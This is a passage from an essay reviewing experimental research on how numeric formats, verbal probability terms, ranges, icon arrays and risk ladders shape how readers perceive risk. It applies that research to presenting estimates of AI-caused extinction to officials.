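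Research gives contradictory advice about how vivid a message should be. Sunstein's argument favours a plain description because gruesome detail makes people forget the odds, while Slovic's favours an image or a person because people feel little when they read a plain death toll. Both can be right, since Sunstein's argument is about attention to probability and Slovic's is about attention to magnitude, but anyone writing a single message has to choose between them. If the aim is to inform, a plain description is safer for most audiences. People who feel too little can still get the number right, but the arsenic experiment suggests that frightened people may stop using it. Officials who read casualty projections all day may be an exception.

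Schubert and colleagues' results give communicators a reason to talk about future generations. But a speaker who tells the audience how much unborn people should count is persuading rather than informing, because that is a moral question.

Being open about uncertainty may also make people less responsive to the size of a risk. In the insurance experiment by Schade and colleagues, more people were willing to pay for insurance when the probability was ambiguous than when it was exact, and those who paid were willing to pay more. But increasing the ambiguous probability a thousandfold had almost no effect on what people would pay. If AI is similar, a minister who hears that experts put the risk "somewhere between one in a million and one in three" is less likely to ignore it than one who hears "0.4%", but more likely to respond in the same way whatever the range is.

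## Experiments with words, percentages, frequencies and ranges

An adviser can express a 0.4% risk as a percentage, as 4 in 1,000, as 1 in 250, as "very unlikely", or as a range that contains it. Readers respond differently to these versions, even to those that are numerically equal. None of the experiments in this section is about AI. Most concern diseases, side effects and medical tests, where the risk falls on individual patients rather than on everyone at once, so applying the results to extinction is an extrapolation.

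The fullest account of the evidence is Making Numbers Meaningful, a set of systematic reviews of health experiments up to 2020. Two of its papers, by Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), deal with single probabilities. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* covers how well people find, remember and calculate with a probability. *Part 2* covers how large a probability seems, how much it worries people and what they do about it. The team found moderate or strong evidence that several formats change how large a risk seems, but graded most of the evidence on comprehension as weak or insufficient.

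### Percentages and counts out of a fixed total

For a single risk, neither 0.4% nor 4 in 1,000 is clearly easier to understand. Ancker and colleagues collected six findings on this, and they contradict each other. In one experiment, people found percentages in a table of drug facts more easily than counts per 1,000. In another, they remembered a pair of counts slightly better than a pair of percentages. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013), a consensus of 14 specialists, accepts either format for a single event.

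Avoiding decimals is a minor reason to express small probabilities as counts. In a large study by Holly Witteman and colleagues, people remembered whole-number percentages best, and their recall fell with each extra digit up to three. Rounding the superforecasters' 0.38% to 0.4% loses little, but rounding it to a whole number gives 0%, which implies no risk. Writing 4 in 1,000 avoids the decimal. Researchers disagree about whether people find percentages below 1% harder to understand. Trevena and colleagues suspect that people understand these percentages well enough but have trouble moving the decimal point, as when converting 1 in 1,000 into 0.1%.

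The evidence conflicts more on which format makes a risk feel more dangerous. Five of the six usable comparisons in Ancker and colleagues found no difference in how likely the event seemed, and the sixth changed the layout as well as the format. But in a 2000 experiment by Paul Slovic and colleagues, forensic clinicians deciding whether to discharge a psychiatric patient refused 21% of the time when they read that such patients had a 20% chance of committing violence, and 41% of the time when they read that 20 of every 100 such patients would do so. One explanation, which also appears in *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* (2024), is that a count makes people imagine actual cases, which frightens them.

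*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021) reports four surveys of 5,520 people in Britain, using risks of death from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5. People perceived a risk as higher when it was given as a count out of 10,000 than as a percentage, though the effects were generally small. Freeman's team recommends leading with the percentage and adding the count for balance, which for the running example would be "0.4%, or 40 in 10,000". Trevena's group had seen no advantage in giving both, but it was judging comprehension, while Freeman's team wanted the biases of the two formats to offset each other. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because in *From numerical to empathy* (2025), people estimated small probabilities as higher when they saw a percentage than when they saw a count out of 100.

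Keeping the denominator fixed matters more than choosing between a percentage and a count. Suppose a briefing gives the superforecasters' estimate as 4 in 1,000 and the AI experts' as 3 in 100. A hurried reader might compare 4 with 3 and wrongly conclude that the superforecasters are more worried. Per 1,000, the estimates are 4 and 30. Ancker and colleagues found at least moderate evidence that people calculate better when denominators match. But estimates of AI risk differ so much that no convenient denominator suits them all. The estimates in the table below have different deadlines, so the table compares only the notation.

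| Estimate of extinction or a similar disaster | Percentage | Out of 1,000 | Out of 10 million | 1-in-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | 33% | 333 | 3,333,333 | 1 in 3 |
| AI experts' median | 3% | 30 | 300,000 | 1 in 33 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.4% | 4 | 40,000 | 1 in 250 |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.0002 | 2 | 1 in 5 million |

A denominator of 1,000 works for the first three rows but gives a meaningless fraction in the last. A denominator of 10 million gives whole numbers throughout, if Turner's estimate is rounded, but people understand and remember small denominators such as 100 better than large ones such as 10,000, according to Trevena and colleagues. The practical compromise is to use 1,000 for the main estimates and write "far below 1 in 1,000" for Thorstad's estimate, although this hides how far below it is.

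Counts can also make a risk of extinction sound like a risk that only some people will die. Trevena's group stress that a reader must know what the number is a share of. In their example, a doctor tells patients that an antidepressant carries a "30-50% chance" of sexual problems. The doctor means 30 to 50 of every 100 patients, but some patients think it means 30% of their own sexual encounters. Someone who reads that AI carries a 4 in 1,000 risk of death could make a similar mistake by taking the 1,000 to be people. In a world of 8 billion, that would mean 32 million deaths, with nearly everyone surviving. A 4 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies gives the same expected number of deaths, so checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal the error. The wording "Out of 1,000 ways the century could go, everyone dies in about 4" is clumsier but hard to misread.

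### The 1-in-X format

Doctors and journalists often write risks as "1 in X". Pighin, Savadori and colleagues showed in *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (2011) that this format makes the same risk look larger. They asked 63 women in an Italian maternity ward to imagine a trip to Kenya. Half read that the risk of malaria was 1 in 200, and half that it was 5 in 1,000. Both equal 0.5%, close to the superforecasters' estimate for AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, the women who read 1 in 200 rated the probability at 3.8 and their worry at 5.2, compared with 3.1 and 4.2 for those who read 5 in 1,000. Both groups considered malaria equally severe.

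In further experiments in the same paper, people rated 3 in 48 and 10 in 160 about the same, so the effect required a numerator of 1, not just a smaller denominator. Explaining the risk as a draw from a jar of red and white balls did not remove the effect, so the familiar comparison with drawing marked balls from a bag won't prevent it when readers see "1 in 250". Showing the risk as a grid of symbols did remove the effect.

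The first estimates of the effect were too high. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014), in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, ran five replications, and three found no statistically significant difference. When they pooled these with the original experiments, for 1,131 people in all, the 1-in-X format raised ratings by 0.42 standard deviations. This means that if one person is drawn at random from each group, the one who read the 1-in-X version gives the higher rating about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the format had no effect. People with good numerical skills were as susceptible as everyone else. By 2020, Ancker and colleagues had counted 16 findings with the effect and 6 without, and they graded the evidence as strong.

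Writing a risk as 1 in 200 instead of 5 in 1,000 might make people overestimate it, or might correct a tendency to underestimate it. Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018), in *"1-in-X" bias*, tested this with 975 people, most of whom answered on numerical scales, so their answers could be compared with the true risk. These people overestimated the risk by an average of 6 percentage points when it was written as 1-in-X and 3.5 points when it was written as the equivalent ratio, so the format added to an existing error. It also made people slightly more inclined to cancel an imagined trip. The smallest risk in these experiments was 1.2%, and the percentage scale moved in steps of one point, so nobody could have entered 0.4%.

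The effect can also occur when people have money at stake. Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, gave 1,039 people £1 each across several studies. Participants could give up a few pence for certain or accept a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. Fewer people took the gamble when the chance was written as 1 in 20 than when it was written as 5 in 100. This difference appeared when the certain loss was 5 pence, equal to the expected loss from the gamble, and when it was 6 pence, but not when it was 7 pence. The format seems to affect close decisions and to matter much less when one option is plainly better.

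The cause of the 1-in-X effect is not settled. *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication* (Savadori and Pighin, 2025) summarises experiments in which people found 1-in-X ratios easier to visualise and could more easily think of examples. These findings fit the idea that readers picture one victim, perhaps themselves. If so, the effect may be weaker for AI, because "a 1 in 250 chance that everyone dies" has no single victim to picture. But the effect persisted when participants were told to imagine a group, which counts against that explanation.

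The "1 in 250" format also makes it harder to compare two risks. The denominator gets bigger as the risk gets smaller, so someone who glances at 1 in 250 and 1 in 1,000 may take the second for the larger risk. David Grimes and Gillian Snively tested this in 1999 with 633 women, using risks close to those at issue here. They found that 73% correctly picked the larger risk when the choice was between 2.6 and 8.9 per 1,000, but 56% did when the same risks were written as 1 in 384 and 1 in 112, compared with the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

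The number format also distorts how people judge changes in risk. Pighin and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Suk and colleagues in which people chose which of two charity campaigns to give real money to. Both campaigns would cut a death rate by the same amount, but the cut was described as from 1 in 181 to 1 in 667 for one and from 55 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000 for the other. More people chose the campaign with the 1-in-X description, and it received larger donations on average. An AI safety group could use the 1-in-X format to gain support while giving only accurate numbers, but the extra support would come from the notation.

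Trevena's group advise against using the 1-in-X format for any purpose. When a risk is presented alone, as in a headline figure, the format makes it seem modestly larger than it is. The advice is hard to dispute for a briefing that compares several estimates. But it is about numbers that people read, so it doesn't cover the tournament team's use of the format in a survey that asked people to produce their own.

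### Denominator neglect

A 1997 experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi has become the standard warning about expressing risks as counts. Participants rated the danger of various causes of death in two sessions a week apart, with death rates given out of 100 in one and out of 10,000 in the other. They rated a cause that killed 1,286 people in 10,000 as more dangerous than one that killed 24.14 in 100, though the second is almost twice as deadly. They apparently responded to the number of deaths and gave little thought to the total, a tendency psychologists call denominator neglect.

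When people can win a small prize by drawing a red jelly bean, many prefer a tray with 30 red beans in 100 to one with 3 in 10, although the odds are identical. If readers of AI forecasts behave this way, 400 in 100,000 should alarm them more than 4 in 1,000, and 1 in 250 should alarm them least. But Pighin and colleagues found that 1 in 200 seemed bigger than 5 in 1,000, the reverse of the order predicted for the last two.

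Part of the conflict comes from the design of the experiments. People usually compare the two trays of jelly beans side by side, whereas each person in the 1-in-X experiments judges only one ratio. Yamagishi's participants didn't see both versions at once either, but Pighin and colleagues point out that he stated the denominator only at the start of each session. People may have stopped thinking about it by the tenth cause of death. That makes his result weaker evidence about a phrase such as "4 in 1,000", which includes the total.

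Later work has given the effect little support for single risks. Ancker and colleagues report five further comparisons of larger and smaller denominators, four of which found no difference in how likely the event seemed. In another study, grids with larger denominators raised worry about two rare side effects but not about two common ones, which is a reason for some caution with a probability as low as 0.4%.

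Yamagishi's experiment is still a good guide to how readers respond when a writer states the total only once. If a report mentions the world's 8 billion people on its first page and "32 million expected deaths" on its tenth, readers may react to the 32 million alone.

### What readers take "unlikely" to mean

Many officials would prefer a word to any of these numbers, but readers interpret the same word as different probabilities. Fallon, Bargary and colleagues (2024), in *Words and numbers*, asked 203 medical and journalism students in Ireland to place "unlikely" on a scale from 0 (will definitely not happen) to 10 (definitely will). The typical answer was 2, or a 20% chance, and the middle half of the journalism students ranged from 1 to 3. For "a chance", a quarter of the medical students answered 3 or lower and half answered 5 or higher. Calling the superforecasters' 0.4% "unlikely" may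 therefore lead these readers to imagine a probability 50 times as high. The scale exaggerates this gap somewhat, because its lowest whole number above zero stands for 10%.

The number people attach to a word also depends on how the researcher asks. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), a study in Scotland, 54% of end users took "likely" to mean 50% or less when they answered with a frequency. Only 16% to 18% did so when they answered with a percentage or a degree of certainty.

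The clearest evidence that words make small risks seem larger comes from medical research. European drug regulators call a side effect "common" if it affects between 1% and 10% of patients, and "uncommon" if it affects 0.4%. In all twelve of the strongest findings on these labels in Ancker and colleagues, people who read the word thought the side effect more likely or felt more concerned than people who read the matching number. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten randomised trials and also found that commonly used verbal labels led people to overestimate side effects. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* (2020), people who read only words gave higher and less accurate estimates than people who read words with numbers, and the gap was wider for low probabilities.

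The inflation might be worse for AI, where the possible outcomes include human extinction. Adam Harris and Adam Corner reported in 2011 that people give the same probability word a higher number when the outcome is more severe.

Two phrases can suggest the same probability but lead people to different decisions, because a positive phrase makes them think of reasons why something might happen and a negative phrase makes them think of reasons why it might not. In a 1999 study, Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun asked people whether a patient with migraines should try a new treatment. Some read that there was "some possibility" it would help, and others that its helpfulness was "quite uncertain". People put both phrases at roughly a 30% chance, yet about nine in ten recommended the treatment after reading the first phrase and only about a third after reading the second.

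"Unlikely" is a negative phrase in this sense. "It is unlikely that AI will cause extinction" makes readers think of reasons it won't, while "there is a small chance that AI will cause extinction" makes them think of reasons it might. So a minister who hears "unlikely" could overestimate the chance and still see less reason to act. Marie Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues reported in 2025 that people thought there was less scientific agreement behind climate projections described as "unlikely" than behind those described as having a "small probability". If forecasters agree that the chance of an outcome is small and call it "unlikely", readers may instead take them to mean that they don't agree it will happen.

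Numbers can also slant people's judgments. A 0.4% chance of extinction is also a 99.6% chance that extinction won't happen. In about half of the comparable medical findings in Ancker and colleagues, people judged a danger less likely when they read only the chance of escaping it. Stating both chances, as in "4 in 1,000 end in extinction and 996 don't", is the obvious way to avoid favoring either framing.

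### The climate panel's likelihood scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, tried to solve the problem by defining its terms numerically. In its reports, "unlikely" means a probability of 0–33%, "very unlikely" 0–10%, "extremely unlikely" 0–5% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0–1%. Matching terms cover high probabilities, so "very likely" means 90–100%.

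In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues asked people to read sentences from the panel's reports and state what probability each one conveyed. Readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". Giving readers the conversion table helped less than printing the range inside the sentence, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)". Budescu's team repeated the test in 2014 with samples from 24 countries and 17 languages and found the same pattern. Adding numbers again brought readers closer to the intended meaning and helped them tell the terms apart.

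Other work supports putting the number next to the word. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, compared words, numbers and both together in an experiment with 1,202 people. Readers matched the intended scale and distinguished low from high probabilities better with numbers, or with both, than with words alone. Trevena and colleagues report that, in sixteen trials of medical decision aids, patients who received numerical estimates were 1.7 times as likely to understand the risk accurately as patients who did not. Intelligence agencies have the same difficulty with their own word scales.

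In one medical experiment, adding a verbal label to a 1-in-X figure made the risk seem larger, but Ancker and colleagues found too little consistent evidence to say what labels usually do. An adviser who has a number should lead with it and treat the label as optional.

The panel's scale would be of little use for AI even if everyone read it correctly. Its ranges overlap, so all four terms apply to the superforecasters' 0.4%. The narrowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", also applies to Thorstad's 1 in 5 million, which is 20,000 times smaller, and printing "0–1%" beside the term would not distinguish the two estimates. The experts' 3% is "extremely unlikely" on this scale, but few people who hold that estimate would describe a chance of human extinction that way. Scientists designed the scale for findings about the climate, where a 1% chance is usually the least interesting end of the distribution.

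### Ranges and trust

Giving a range is more honest than giving a single number when nobody knows the probability well, but officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter tested this in five experiments, published in 2020. The 5,780 participants read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming, and one of the experiments ran inside a live BBC News article. Some participants saw a single figure, some saw the figure with a numerical range, and some saw a verbal warning that the true figure could be higher or lower.

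People noticed the uncertainty in every case, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly after the verbal warning. A writer who follows "3%" with a range containing half of the experts' estimates should therefore lose less trust than one who adds "though this is very uncertain". The experiments concerned present or past facts with fairly narrow ranges, so they are better evidence about unemployment statistics than about forecasts of extinction. Few other studies have looked at the question. Of the 465 findings that Ancker and colleagues tabulate, 16 concerned trust, and five of those involved ways of showing uncertainty.

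Ranges have an uncertain effect on how big a risk seems. In five of the twelve comparisons in the same review, people judged the event more likely, or felt more worried, when they saw a range or another display of uncertainty instead of a single figure. The other seven showed no difference. A verbal explanation of uncertainty, such as a reminder that nobody can predict one person's future, made no difference in any of the three findings on it. Ranges may also be harder to understand. Ancker and colleagues report weak evidence that people answer questions about "10%" more accurately than questions about "8 to 12%".

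### Ranges that come from disagreement

A range such as 8% to 12% usually means that one set of researchers measured something imprecisely, but the range of estimates for AI catastrophe reflects disagreement among people, many of whom are confident that the others are wrong. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on scientific uncertainty in 2020 and found that numerical error ranges had neutral or positive effects on audiences, whereas disagreement between experts tended to have negative effects, including on credibility. The reassuring findings of van der Bles and colleagues on numerical ranges therefore can't be assumed to apply to public disagreement between experts.

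Disagreement among experts can also make people more cautious. In 2011 Laure Cabantous, Howard Kunreuther and colleagues asked American insurers to set premiums for floods, hurricanes and house fires. In one version the experts agreed on a range of probabilities, and in another groups of experts gave conflicting exact figures. The insurers charged more in both versions than when they knew the probability. For floods and hurricanes they charged most when the experts conflicted, but for house fires they charged more when the experts agreed on a range than when they conflicted. Kip Viscusi reported in 1997 that members of the public who received conflicting estimates gave too much weight to the more alarming one. People may give the most extra weight to the worst estimate when the risk is a catastrophe, but two studies are weak evidence for that.

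A wide range also lets people believe what they already wanted to. Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues found in 2017 that people's motives and worldviews affected which part of a range they thought most probable. The effect shrank when the researchers made clear how the probability was distributed within the range.

The range of estimates for AI is much wider than the ranges in most of this work. If the range given is "somewhere between one in a million and one in three", a reader who averages the two ends gets about 17%, while a reader who takes their geometric mean gets about 0.06%. The first figure is nearly 300 times the second. Both midpoints are defensible, so a sceptic and a worried reader can each take the same range as confirming their views.

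Few studies have directly tested a single probability range that runs from negligible to enormous. The review by Ancker and colleagues has only one usable finding that compares narrow and wide intervals, and it has no category for disagreement between experts. The closest evidence is the insurance experiment by Schade and colleagues, in which multiplying a vague probability by a thousand barely changed what people would pay. But that experiment compared low and high vague probabilities and did not show anyone a single range that covered both.

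Until someone runs that test, Dieckmann's result best supports saying where the estimates lie and who gave them. A communicator could write, "The typical AI expert said 3%, the typical superforecaster said 0.4%, and a few people gave figures far above or below both." This is longer than a bare range, but it shows readers that the extremes are individual opinions and gives them less freedom to place the middle wherever they like.

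### Risks below 1% and events that can happen only once

The best evidence on the 1-in-X format is for probabilities near 0.4%. The original malaria experiment used 0.5%, and the comparison by Grimes and Snively used 0.26% and 0.89%. Pighin and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which people were less willing to holiday in a country where "1 in 3811" residents had COVID-19 than in one where 26 in 100,000 did, though both rates are about 0.026%. Freeman's surveys, which compared percentages with counts, tested probabilities as low as 0.01%. The well-known studies of denominator neglect used death rates above 10%, the real-money gambles used 5%, and the lowest term in Budescu's tests was "very unlikely", which covers anything up to 10%. None of these studies can show how readers interpret a probability as small as 1 in 5 million.

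Another problem with using counts for extinction risk is that much of the enthusiasm for them comes from research on "natural frequencies", which in the strict sense are counts that keep track of two connected events. Trevena's group give the example of 10,000 people, of whom 30 have bowel cancer. Of those 30, 15 test positive, as do 300 of the 9,970 healthy people. Readers can see that 15 of the 315 positive results are real cancers, which is much harder to work out from percentages. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (2025), 36% of answers to such a problem were right with natural frequencies and 22% with odds. These results are about combining probabilities, so they aren't evidence that 4 in 1,000 is better than 0.4% when there is only one probability to read.

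This argument can still help with AI when an estimate depends on a condition, because imaginary futures can be counted as easily as patients. In the earlier example, someone gives rapid and slow AI progress equal odds, with a 10% chance of catastrophe if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Out of 100 possible futures, 50 have rapid progress, and 5 of those end in catastrophe. The other 50 have slow progress, and 1 of those ends in catastrophe. The reader can add these to get 6 in 100 without knowing how to multiply probabilities.

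Two other arguments for frequencies do fail when the risk is human extinction from AI. Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Fracture Probability*, repeats the common claim that people find counts easier because they specify a group, as in "18 out of 100 women like you". Here there is no such group, because there aren't 1,000 civilisations like ours that have built advanced AI. *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* (2024) summarises the other argument, that human minds evolved to record how often people encounter events, long before anyone invented percentages. Nobody has encountered the extinction of their own species, so people have no such record to help them understand "4 in 1,000".

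A frequency such as "4 in 1,000" suggests that somebody counted cases, so a writer who uses one for AI catastrophe has to say that it describes a belief. Readers who want a real group to compare it with can use the forecaster's other predictions. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about 4 of every 1,000 events they give a 0.4% chance will happen.

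## Experiments with icon arrays, risk ladders and logarithmic scales

Someone who reads "4 in 1,000" has to imagine the other 996 cases. A picture can show them and can also place a risk beside larger and smaller ones. None of the experiments in this section tested pictures of AI risk. Most concern medical treatments or COVID-19.

### How icon arrays work

An icon array is a grid of symbols, some of them coloured to show how many cases out of the total are affected. To show the superforecasters' 0.4%, a designer could draw 1,000 symbols in 25 rows of 40 and colour four of them. The reader sees the total as well as the count, which counteracts denominator neglect.

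*Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health*, a review, describes an experiment on how people judge a drug's benefit. In one version, participants read that 5 of 100 patients who took the drug had died, compared with 80 of 800 who hadn't taken it. The drug halved the death rate, from 10% to 5%, but anyone who compares 5 with 80 and ignores the group sizes will think it prevents nearly all deaths. When people had only the numbers, 71% of those with low numeracy (skill in using numbers) overestimated the benefit, compared with 25% of those with high numeracy. A pair of icon arrays would have a twentieth of one grid coloured and a tenth of the other. Nguyen concludes that adding icon arrays to numbers substantially improves understanding, even among people with very low numeracy, and that the benefit lasts.

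It is less clear whether icon arrays are better than other pictures. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* found little evidence in earlier research that they help people with low numeracy more than other graphs do. It cites a survey in which people on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, understood risks better from bar graphs.

Icon arrays may make a risk both clearer and more upsetting. In *Too Worried to Judge*, a study of medical decisions, participants found icon arrays easier to understand than frequencies. They were also more sensitive to differences in probability when they saw icons, rating 20% and 33% differently, but gave the two equivalent ratings when they read frequencies. The icons also had a greater emotional impact.

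Animated icon arrays did worse than still ones. In *Animated Graphics for Comparing Two Risks*, Zikmund-Fisher, Witteman and colleagues (2012) asked 4,198 American adults to imagine they had thyroid cancer and to choose between two treatments. Both treatments caused fatigue in 11% of patients, but one caused mouth and throat problems in 16% and the other in 14%, so the second was better. Each participant saw these risks in one of ten versions of a 100-square icon array. Two versions were still, with the coloured squares either grouped together or scattered. In the other eight, the coloured squares appeared one at a time, shuffled between random positions, slid from a scatter into a group, or did some combination of these.

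Among people with higher numeracy, 85% chose the better treatment when shown a still grid of grouped squares, compared with 77% when the squares were scattered and 68% when they had to press a button to shuffle scattered squares. People with lower numeracy chose correctly about three-quarters of the time whichever version they saw. No animation did significantly better than the still, grouped grid, though making grouped squares appear one by one did about as well. Zikmund-Fisher's team suspects that numerate people count the squares and that movement stops them.

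The experiment suggests that scattering the squares makes the size of the risk harder to judge. Designers scatter them to show that chance decides who is affected, and they might do the same in a grid of possible futures to show that nobody knows which future will happen. A caption is a better place to explain the role of chance.

### One red dot in a million

Icon arrays become impractical when risks are very small. Showing a risk of 1 in 100,000 as one coloured icon requires an array of 100,000 icons. At 1,000 icons per page, that array would fill 100 pages, and an array for Thorstad's figure of 1 in 5 million would fill 5,000 pages.

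An icon array on a scrolling screen can show a risk of one in a million. On 13 April 2021, American health officials paused use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six reports of a serious blood clotting condition among about 6.8 million doses. Two days later, Fansher, Adkins and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,052 people, reported in *Icon arrays reduce concern over COVID-19 vaccine side effects* (2022). Everyone read about the pause, with the risk given as "6 people", "6 in 6.8 million people" or "0.0001% of people". About half then scrolled through a million dots, one of which was red.

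Participants rated how much the news had increased their hesitancy, their concern about the vaccine's safety and their reluctance to recommend it. The team averaged the answers on a scale from 0 (no increase) to 1 (a large increase). The average was 0.66 without the dots and 0.53 with them, and the wording of the number made little difference. In a second experiment with 851 people, the dots lowered the average from 0.63 to 0.52. A third group also saw 10,000 green dots for the lives the vaccine would save. Their average was about 0.5, so showing the benefit added no clear reassurance.

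Fansher and colleagues acknowledge that the red dot may not have mattered. People find it hard to picture a million of anything, and participants may have learned how large the number is just by scrolling past a million dots. The experiments didn't compare the dots with another kind of graph, and they relied on participants' own judgments of how much their attitudes had changed.

Participants in this study read that the risk was 0.0001%, which is one in a million. *Narrative visualizations* (Fansher, Walls and colleagues, 2025) describes the same picture as showing a risk of about 0.000001%, which is one in 100 million. Because even specialists can add two zeros by mistake when citing their own result, a ministerial briefing should probably give the count as well as the percentage.

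### Would the same picture make people dismiss extinction?

A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would produce the same picture, with one red dot and 999,999 grey ones. A person who had feared a 5% chance and now accepts one in a million would be justified in feeling somewhat reassured. Freeman and colleagues found this kind of adjustment in their British surveys about COVID-19. People who imagined learning that their own risk of death was 0.1% or 0.01% reported less worry than before, and those who imagined 20% reported more.

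But the grid shows only how likely the outcome is. In the vaccine picture, each dot is a person, and the red dot is one patient with a blood clot. In the extinction picture, each dot is a possible future, and in the red one 8 billion people die. At one in a million, 6.8 million vaccinations lead to about 7 clots, while the extinction risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. An official equally unconcerned by both pictures ignores a more than thousandfold difference in expected loss. But for someone who thinks only about their own survival, the two risks are about the same, or the vaccine's is slightly smaller because not every clot kills.

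The crowd of dots in the vaccine picture may also reassure readers by making them feel safer among a million others. Price and Matthews (2009), in *From group diffusion to ratio bias*, confirmed that people feel less at risk when more people are exposed to a threat, even when they know the probability. Being one of many offers no protection from extinction, but a reader who misses the caption on a picture of extinction risk may take the grey dots for survivors.

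My expectation would be that the extinction picture reassures less than the vaccine picture, though still enough to make some people dismiss the risk.

Researchers could easily compare two interpretations of an icon array by showing two groups the same grid, telling one group that the dots are people and the other that they are possible futures, and varying the number of red dots.

The number of red dots matters because few estimates of AI risk are as low as one in a million. In a million-dot grid, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.4% would be 4,000 red dots and the AI experts' 3% would be 30,000. A grid with a single red dot represents only the most sceptical estimates, so using it to illustrate "the risk from AI" favours the sceptics.

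### Risk ladders

A risk ladder is a vertical scale that places a risk among more familiar ones. IMI PROTECT's *An example of risk ladder* reproduces one for radon, which lists radon levels beside the extra cancer deaths they cause and the number of cigarettes a day that would be as dangerous. The ladder helps people who don't know what a picocurie per litre is, though smokers and non-smokers may react differently to the cigarette comparison.

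A risk's position on the ladder changes how threatening it seems, even when the number stays the same. In *High Risk or Low*, Sandman, Weinstein and Miller (1994) asked New Jersey homeowners to imagine a particular level of radon or asbestos in their homes and read a brochure about it. The level appeared a quarter of the way up the ladder for some people and, because the ladder covered a different range, three-quarters of the way up for others. In both experiments, the higher position made the threat seem greater, but it increased people's intention to fix the problem in only one. The actual size of the risk also affected people's answers. Sandman and colleagues conclude that communicators can design ladders to emphasise what they choose. Someone who only wants to inform could therefore sway readers without meaning to.

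Persoskie and Downs (2015), in *Experimental tests of risk ladders in the elicitation of perceived likelihood*, found that people gave very different estimates of rare dangers depending on whether they answered as "1 in X" or as a count out of 100,000. Looking at a risk ladder first did not reduce the difference.

### Logarithms and improbability scores

The rungs of an ordinary risk ladder rise by equal amounts, such as 10%, 20% and 30%. Turner's one in three fits on it, but the superforecasters' 0.4% and Thorstad's 1 in 5 million both end up at the bottom. On a logarithmic scale, each rung is the same multiple of the one below, such as 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%.

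The logarithm of a number, in base 10, is the power of 10 that gives the number. Because 1,000 is 10^3, its logarithm is 3. One in a thousand is 10^(−3), so its logarithm is −3. David Ritchie, who worked in computing at the American physics laboratory Fermilab, proposed turning this into a score for the public. In Ritchie (2005), in *The Improbability Scale*, the formula is:

score = −log10(p)

The score is −log₁₀(p), where p is the probability of the event. A certain event scores 0, and each additional point means the event is ten times less likely. A probability of 3%, or 3 × 10^(−2), scores 2 − 0.48, or about 1.5, because the logarithm of 3 is about 0.48. A probability of 1 in 30 million scores 7 + 0.48, or about 7.5. The six-point difference means the first event is about a million times more likely.

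| Event or estimate | Probability | Improbability score |
|---|---|---|
| Turner's estimate | 1 in 3 | 0.5 |
| AI experts' median | 3% | 1.5 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.4% | 2.4 |
| Tomorrow is a given person's birthday | 1 in 365 | 2.6 |
| Lightning strikes a given American this year | 1 in 280,000 | 5.4 |
| Thorstad's estimate | 1 in 5 million | 6.7 |
| An event with odds of 1 in 30 million | 1 in 30 million | 7.5 |

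The scores are short and avoid strings of zeros. They also make it easy to calculate the probability that several events all happen, because multiplying probabilities means adding scores. Ritchie gives the example of being struck by lightning on one's birthday, which scores 5.4 + 2.6 = 8.0. The rule works for AI if each later probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. A 50% chance of rapid progress scores 0.3, and a 10% chance of catastrophe given rapid progress scores 1.0. Together they score 1.3, which is 5%.

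But people can't add scores when either of two events would be enough to cause a catastrophe. If slow progress contributes another 1% chance, which scores 2.0, the total is 6%, which scores about 1.2. A reader would have to convert both scores back into probabilities to work this out. The scale is also reversed, with higher scores meaning less danger, and it makes important changes look trivial. A safety rule that lowered the chance of extinction from 0.4% to 0.3% would save 8 million lives in expectation but move the score only from 2.4 to 2.5.

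Ritchie expected the public to understand a space shuttle's 1 in 200 chance of failure better as "2.3" on a logarithmic scale, once they knew the scores of familiar events. He offered no experiment to support this. For readers unfamiliar with logarithms, "2.4" alone is probably less informative than "4 in 1,000".

### The Paling scale and the COVID-19 study

The Paling perspective scale is a chart that places a new risk among everyday ones on a logarithmic scale, so that common and extremely rare events fit on the same page. Freeman and colleagues cite one study in which the chart made a risk seem larger than text did, and another in which it made no difference. In the first study, participants who read text saw no other risks for comparison, so the chart's comparisons may have caused the effect.

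Freeman's study is the most useful test of linear against logarithmic ladders. In summer 2020, her group at Cambridge used surveys and interviews with family doctors and members of the public to design a way to tell people their chance of dying if they caught COVID-19. In one survey, participants saw a 12% risk on either a linear or a logarithmic ladder. The researchers expected the logarithmic version to look more alarming because it puts 12% much higher. On a logarithmic ladder from 0.01% to 100%, for example, 12% is about three-quarters of the way up.

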